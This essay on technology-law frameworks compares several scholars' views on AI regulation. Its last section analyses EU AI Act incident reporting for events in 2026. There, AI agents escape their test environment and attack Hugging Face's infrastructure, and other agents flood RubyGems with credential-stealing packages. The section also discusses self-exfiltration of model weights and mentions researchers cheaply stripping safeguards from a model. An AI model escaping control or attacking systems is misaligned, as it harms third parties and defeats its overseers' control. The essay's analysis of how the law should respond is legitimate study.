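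Crootof and Ard show that how tech-specific or tech-neutral a law is doesn't depend on whether it is a rule or a standard, though people often confuse the two distinctions. A rule in this narrower sense draws a bright line, while a standard requires something like reasonable behaviour and leaves the details to whoever applies it. A town ordinance that tells people using leaf blowers to "exercise courtesy" is a tech-specific standard. An ordinance against noise above 50 decibels between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. is a tech-neutral rule, so a legislature can provide certainty without naming a device.

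The law professor Paul Ohm sees an advantage in the short life of tech-specific law. A statute that governs only telephones will not govern the internet, so it lapses when people move to the new technology. Lawmakers then have to reconsider the law because the technology has changed, whereas the date in an ordinary sunset clause may be arbitrary. Ohm's argument is most persuasive when lawmakers know little and might do more harm than good with a lasting rule. But if the legislature doesn't return to the subject, the lapse leaves a gap in the law. The argument also works better when a new technology replaces an old one than when the old one changes and keeps its name. The New York elevator law, for example, did not lapse, because it still covered elevators without operators.

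The October 2025 draft of *Technology Law* defines tech-specific law more narrowly, as law that regulates artifacts, and tech-neutral law as law that regulates actors or activities. This is simpler, but it makes some rules harder to classify. For example, a rule that applies only to employers who use facial recognition is tech-specific in the 2021 article, because it singles out the users of one technology. Under the draft's definition it could count as tech-neutral, since it regulates actors, although it would become obsolete as soon as employers switched to something else. The article's definition is more useful for predicting whether a rule will become obsolete.

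### Rethinking a regime

Sometimes a technology undermines an assumption on which a whole body of law depends. Much US gun regulation assumes that the government can control, or at least record, gun sales, but printing a gun at home involves no sale. Congress could redefine "manufacturer" to include people who print guns at home, but that alone would not let the government know a gun existed, because there would still be no sale to record. Crootof and Ard conclude that the aims and methods of any regime built on monitoring sales, including sales of drugs and houses, must be reassessed.

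Technology can also change what people want a regime to do. US property law once treated an owner's rights as close to absolute, at least in theory. Industrialists could not lay railway lines or flood land for mills without interfering with their neighbours' property, and courts moved towards balancing one owner's rights against another's. Crootof and Ard note that the balance clearly favoured the wealthy. In other cases, people name a protection they had taken for granted when technology threatens it. After the portable camera appeared, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis searched existing law and argued that it implied a general right to privacy, which no court had yet recognised. Courts and legislatures later adopted it.

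Crootof and Ard would reassess a legal regime only in "extreme cases", but they give examples of such cases rather than a test for recognising them. In retrospect, railways clearly needed a new kind of regulator, but someone facing a new technology has to guess whether the whole regime no longer works or only one of its rules. The guess matters because reassessment can throw an entire legal field into disarray.

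### Cars that repossess themselves

This lack of a test supports Michael Madison's view, in his Jotwell review, that the framework is better for understanding problems than for judging them. He agreed that analogies were the right way to get from one rule to a pattern of rules, but noted that success would depend on empirical claims about how lawyers reason, which were outside the article's scope. *Aereo* also supports his criticism, because legal salience explains the disagreement in that case without resolving it.

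*Remote Repossession* (Crootof, 2024) later applied the steps to a single problem. In February 2023, the US Patent Office published Ford's application for a system that could order a self-driving car to drive to a repossession site. Ford said at the time that it had no plans to deploy the system, Snopes reported. It abandoned the application in late 2023, according to Rossmann Group's wiki page *Ford repossession patent*, so the case remains hypothetical.

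US commercial law allows lenders to seize a car without going to court. *Slavery, Self-Help, and Secured Transactions*, an article in the *California Law Review*, explains that their only constraint is a duty not to "breach the peace", a term the commercial code deliberately leaves courts to define. Repossession agents have towed cars with the debtors locked inside and forced others off highways. A car that drives itself away avoids such confrontations, so a lawyer concerned only with violence between agents and debtors might welcome it.

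Crootof agrees that it would reduce those dangers, but she identifies three new ones. The car could injure its owner or damage the owner's property. It could hurt a third party when nobody was obviously responsible. What she calls structural rights could also erode. These are protections consumers now have without any law spelling them out, and they might include dealing with a human being before losing the car.

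In the *Technology Law* draft, Crootof writes that the usual analysis would have ended with advice to judges about how to interpret repossession law. Instead, the first step led her to the structural rights, and the second led her to recommend that lawmakers codify them in advance.

This partly answers Madison by showing that someone can use the framework to reach a definite recommendation, although in this case it was one of its authors. The decisive judgments were still her own, since nothing in the three steps establishes that borrowers deserve a human encounter before they lose a car. A lender could argue that sending an agent was only an expense, that borrowers paid for it through higher interest rates, and that nobody had a right to it.

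The choice of precaution can be disputed in the same way. The argument about burdens supports Crootof, since people who have fallen behind on car payments are scattered and short of money, while lenders and carmakers are well placed to lobby. But someone who expected self-driving repossession to prevent more injuries than it caused would consider every year of delay harmful.

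## How scholars of AI governance have used the framework

The AI governance scholar Matthijs Maas was working on a general account of law and technology at about the same time as Crootof and Ard. In *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption* (2020), Liu, Maas and four co-authors developed a model of how AI unsettles legal systems. They wanted an alternative to what they call "whack-a-mole", in which scholars and regulators react to each AI problem as it appears.

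Liu and colleagues' main example is the first laws on deepfakes. In 2019, Virginia banned deepfakes used for non-consensual pornography, and California and China followed with their own bans that autumn. Liu and colleagues argue that these laws addressed the uses that had frightened the public, and that legislators paid less attention to older and cheaper ways of faking images, or to AI-generated text, which propagandists might find more useful. Like Crootof and Ard, they complain that lawyers separately study related problems, such as liability for autonomous weapons and for self-driving cars.

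In the model, a technology gives people new abilities that can disrupt existing regulation. The law may develop in response, technology may displace established legal practices, or the legal regime may break down.

Crootof and Ard cite Liu and colleagues' article with approval for its criticism of fragmented research, but they reject its threshold for calling a technology "legally disruptive". Liu and colleagues use the term only for a technology that could displace core legal presumptions, subvert legal principles or systematically distort how a legal system works.

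A threshold does help someone decide what to work on first. Liu and colleagues complain that regulators' attention follows hype and shocking demonstrations, and a test of how severely a technology disrupts the legal system would correct for that. Crootof and Ard offer no such test, and their method applies equally to an outdated rest rule for truckers and to the collapse of a treaty. But a regulator who looked only for disruptive technologies would never examine the truckers' rule, and most regulators probably see far more problems of that size than of the treaty's.

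### Maas on sociotechnical change

In his chapter *Aligning AI Regulation to Sociotechnical Change* (2021), Maas criticises two common approaches to AI regulation. Technology-centred approaches consider AI applications one at a time, and law-centred approaches focus on how AI affects existing legal fields or doctrines. He thinks both are useful but often siloed.

Maas would complement them by studying how, when and why AI applications lead to "sociotechnical change", meaning change in what people can do and how they relate to each other. He argues that this helps policymakers recognise when AI gives them a real reason for new regulation. It should also help them decide which problems to address first and when to act.

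It is unclear how much of this comes from Crootof and Ard. In the chapter's abstract, Maas writes that he draws on theories from the emerging field of "TechLaw", Crootof and Ard's name for the subject, but he doesn't say whose theories. The phrase "sociotechnical change" is older than their article. The Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses used it in the title of a 2017 handbook chapter, which Crootof and Ard cite. Maas shares their dislike of silos and their interest in how people use a technology, but in the abstract he doesn't credit them with his central idea or with the six "problem logics" he uses to classify AI issues.

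His starting point could reveal problems that theirs might miss. If employers lawfully replaced many of their workers with AI, society would change a great deal, but the law might remain clear. Under the 2021 article's definitions, a legal actor would have reason to examine this change only if some existing rule had stopped serving its purpose. But a judge deciding whether an old statute covers a new device will get more help from Crootof and Ard.

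Maas's book *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025) keeps sociotechnical change as the first of its three themes. The others are changes that AI causes in international law and political changes among the many institutions that govern AI. Rayón-Viña's review of the book (2026) lists six problem logics: ethical challenges, security threats, physical safety risks, structural changes, common benefits and disruption of governance. A regulator would identify which of these dominates in a particular case and choose a legal tool to match.

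The book also extends the 2020 model from law to governance in general. In Rayón-Viña's account, governance develops when AI exposes loopholes or grey areas and the rules change to address them. AI displaces governance when it automates or replaces established legal practices. Governance is at risk of destruction when the law cannot adapt. For example, states have struggled to regulate cyberweapons, which have no clear physical signature. People can also use AI to attack the law directly by manipulating public opinion or exploiting weaknesses in multilateral institutions.

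Maas goes much further than Crootof and Ard on who should decide. He expects AI governance to remain spread across many overlapping institutions, and prefers this to a single global body because he thinks such institutions will adapt faster. Rayón-Viña doubts that many public administrations have the staff to use his scheme. She also finds that he says little about who gains and loses from each reform, or why people who profit from secrecy would accept limits on it. Crootof and Ard are stronger on this point, since their second step involves identifying who would have to campaign for a change in the law.

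### Predictive and generative AI

Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2025) cite Crootof and Ard in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*. They distinguish predictive AI, which developers train for one task, such as estimating whether a borrower will repay a loan, from generative AI, which learns general patterns from huge amounts of data and can then do many tasks. They argue that policymakers designed most of their tools for predictive AI, and that generative AI differs in four ways that matter.

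The most important feature of generative AI for regulation is its generality. Predictive systems for hiring, lending and housing all help people make decisions about other people, so they raise similar concerns about fairness and privacy, and one law can address them together. Generative AI can write children's stories, legal documents and computer code, and these uses share no such risk. A law covering all of them can be based on little except technical traits, such as the size of the model. Wang and colleagues expect such rules to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

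Generative AI is also harder to evaluate. A tester can compare a predictive system's answers with known outcomes, but a generative model has no single task to test, and its behaviour changes as people prompt and adapt it. Wang and colleagues raise this problem as an objection to California's SB 1047, a vetoed bill that would have required developers to assess, before release, whether a model could cause critical harm.

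The other two differences concern law and responsibility. Generative AI raises issues that predictive AI rarely raised, such as defamation and help with biological weapons, and each issue has its own body of law and experts. Responsibility is also harder to assign, because the company that builds a general model often cannot foresee what other firms will do with it.

Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators target AI's uses and consequences. They warn that companies can redesign a product to escape a technical definition. They cite Aereo, a television service that lost in the Supreme Court. An earlier ruling had allowed a recording service partly because each customer had a separate copy. Aereo gave every customer a separate antenna and a separate copy while delivering much the same service as a cable company.

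They accept rules based on technical traits as a last resort, under three conditions. A tech-neutral rule must be demonstrably impractical, the risk must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits must outweigh the harms. One candidate is requiring image generators to include filters against non-consensual intimate images of real people.

They also want regulators to look beyond AI to the whole "risk chain" that leads to a harm. For a biological weapon, the chain runs from malicious intent through design and laboratory work to release. Even if AI supplies the knowledge, an attacker still needs biological materials and equipment, so controls on those may still work. Regulators should check whether AI weakens the obstacles that existing rules rely on.

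Wang and colleagues cite "Structuring Techlaw" for its ideas about drafting, mainly the strengths and weaknesses of tech-specific rules. They don't go through the framework's three steps or sort their problems by kind of uncertainty. Someone who did might classify the difficulty of assigning blame under product liability law as an application uncertainty and the failure of audits to do their job as a normative one. They might also say that the need for many kinds of expertise raises an institutional uncertainty.

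### Three positions on AI law

Other legal scholars disagree with Wang and colleagues from opposite directions. Arbel, Tokson and Lin, in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), want to regulate AI as a technology by requiring companies to get a licence before developing a new system or applying one in a new context. They begin with an experiment in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent about $200 removing the safeguards from a language model that Meta had trained at an estimated cost of $5 million. The model then gave advice on recreating the 1918 influenza virus. Once a model is public, anyone can copy it cheaply, so a regulator who waits for someone to misuse it may have no way to withdraw it.

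For catastrophic risks whose probability nobody can estimate, Arbel and colleagues recommend maximin, a rule under which regulators choose the policy with the least bad worst case. Their best argument is that people can correct only some mistakes. A society that develops AI slowly can speed up later, but nobody can undo human extinction.

But caution has bad worst cases too, because it might delay AI that could one day help to stop an exceptionally lethal pandemic. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments could relax the rules in an emergency, but this won't help if nobody has yet developed the AI that the emergency requires. They recognise this problem in a footnote, and answer that a marginal gain in preparedness cannot justify having no regulation at all. That seems right, but it is a clearer argument for some regulation than for licensing every new system.

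Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that people should worry less about protecting the law from the future than about protecting the future from the law. He would leave most AI problems to courts, which can apply general rules on negligence, fraud, and contract. One of his examples is defamation, where liability depends on whether the defendant was at fault in publishing a false statement, not on whether a human wrote it. Courts can therefore apply the existing rule to cases that seem new, such as ChatGPT's false statement that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had been imprisoned for bribery. Dickinson cites a Georgia case about a telephone directory that printed a car repair shop's slogan as "Get it in rear" instead of "Get it in gear".

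Dickinson's strongest argument is that legislators who write a statute for AI have to guess how the technology will develop, while a court hears both sides of a dispute about something that has already happened. The argument is less convincing when nobody can find out why it happened. Dickinson imagines a self-driving car that swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there and hits another vehicle. The cause might lie in the code, the training data or an interaction between several systems. He notes that courts could make the manufacturer prove it took care, or hold it liable without proof of fault. Courts can do either, but only after the injury. No court could compensate people for the kind of catastrophe that Arbel and colleagues fear.

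Crootof and Ard's distinctions help to separate what these scholars disagree about. The authors themselves do not make the comparison below.

| Work | How cautious to be | Legal response | What to regulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbel and colleagues | Precautionary | New law, especially licensing, with lawsuits as a supplement | AI as a technology, along with some of its uses |
| Wang and colleagues | Depends on the use, with precaution for catastrophic risks | Existing law where it works, new rules where it doesn't | Uses and consequences, with technical traits as a last resort |
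| Dickinson | Permissive | Existing general law, which courts extend case by case | Harmful conduct, whatever the technology |

Arbel and colleagues disagree with Dickinson about all three choices, but most fundamentally about caution. He would allow innovation until it demonstrably causes harm, while they would require approval first. Changing who makes the law would not resolve this disagreement, since a legislature could pass a statute that protected AI developers from lawsuits. Dickinson would presumably worry less about such a statute than about a licensing agency.

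Dickinson largely agrees with Wang and colleagues about what to regulate. Both prefer rules that apply to harmful conduct however someone carries it out. They disagree mainly about the legal response, with Wang and colleagues more willing to accept new rules.

Arbel and colleagues think that discrimination, loss of privacy and unemployment are largely inherent in AI, and that regulators must therefore address them during design. Wang and colleagues disagree, because they think most risks depend on how people use a system. The two groups are much closer on biological weapons, where Wang and colleagues accept that waiting for harm may be disastrous.

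Crootof and Ard use public choice theory to warn about permissive rules, but Dickinson uses it to warn about new statutes, because he expects large technology companies to shape them in their own favor. Both warnings could be right, since an industry that can delay a good law can probably also distort an early one. The theory therefore doesn't settle how cautious to be without evidence about how well a particular legislature or agency resists industry pressure.

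The comparison also shows a limitation of the framework. Crootof and Ard discuss what a rule should target near the end of their method, mainly as a question about drafting new law, but people in AI policy often argue about it first.

### The AI Act and the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, were involved, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees such models.

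The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* discusses two other incidents. In May, OpenAI's agents flooded the software registry RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

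LawAI asks whether the EU's AI Act required such reports. It does not use Crootof and Ard's framework, so this report sorts LawAI's arguments into the framework's three kinds of uncertainty.

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" and possible corrective measures to the AI Office (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). But the Act's definition of a serious incident covers an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025), and the Act treats a model as only one component of a system. Legislators added the rules on models after ChatGPT appeared and did not adapt the definition.

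An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of several harms, including death or serious injury, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to property. LawAI thinks that only harm to property could plausibly fit the Hugging Face attack, but "property" in this part of the Act seems to mean physical objects. Nothing physical was damaged, so on a literal reading OpenAI had no duty to report. The *Tallinn Manual* similarly concludes that data is not an "object".

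It is also unclear which models the Act covers. It generally applies to models on the EU market, but the model mainly responsible for the attack was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July while the incident was under way, also took part. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement could bring the whole incident within the Act, including the internal model's role.

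The reporting duty exists so that regulators can learn about dangers that only the developers can see. A model that escapes its controls and attacks another company is clearly such a danger, whether or not it breaks anything physical. A literal reading therefore makes the duty underinclusive relative to its purpose. LawAI wants regulators and courts to read the duty more broadly. EU law gives them some room to do so, because the EU Court of Justice considers a provision's objectives and context as well as its wording.

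The European Commission's guidelines already count serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents. One of their examples is "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights (the numbers that make it work) out of a secure environment. LawAI infers that a breach can count as a serious incident when the model is the attacker. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI signed, contains similar wording.

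The AI Office could amend its guidelines to say so plainly and to include near misses. It could also promise to treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith. But its guidelines do not bind companies or courts, and it cannot rewrite the Act's definition. LawAI is unsure whether the Act would support extending the duty to incidents that involve only internal models.

On this analysis, OpenAI probably had a duty to report the Hugging Face attack if the Commission's reading is correct. The RubyGems case is harder to judge because a duty to report would depend on which models were involved, whether they were on the EU market, and whether flooding a registry and trying to steal credentials amounts to a "serious" breach.

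Crootof and Ard's second step gives another reason to make the reporting duty broad. As with leaded petrol, a narrow duty would hide the evidence people need to campaign for better rules. Reporting is also a mild precaution, since it does not stop a company from developing or releasing anything.

For the third step, the Commission has so far stretched existing law. LawAI recommends new law in California, where SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. SB 53 also covers only incidents involving models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and public data does not confirm whether the internal model behind the Hugging Face attack passed that threshold. LawAI would require developers to report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models, which avoids the weakness that Wang and colleagues see in technical thresholds.

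The framework does not determine how far a court should let the Act's purpose override its wording, how serious a breach must be, or how many reports of near misses the AI Office's staff could usefully read. Two lawyers could agree that the definition is too narrow and that the Office should issue new guidelines, but still disagree about whether OpenAI broke the law by not reporting RubyGems.
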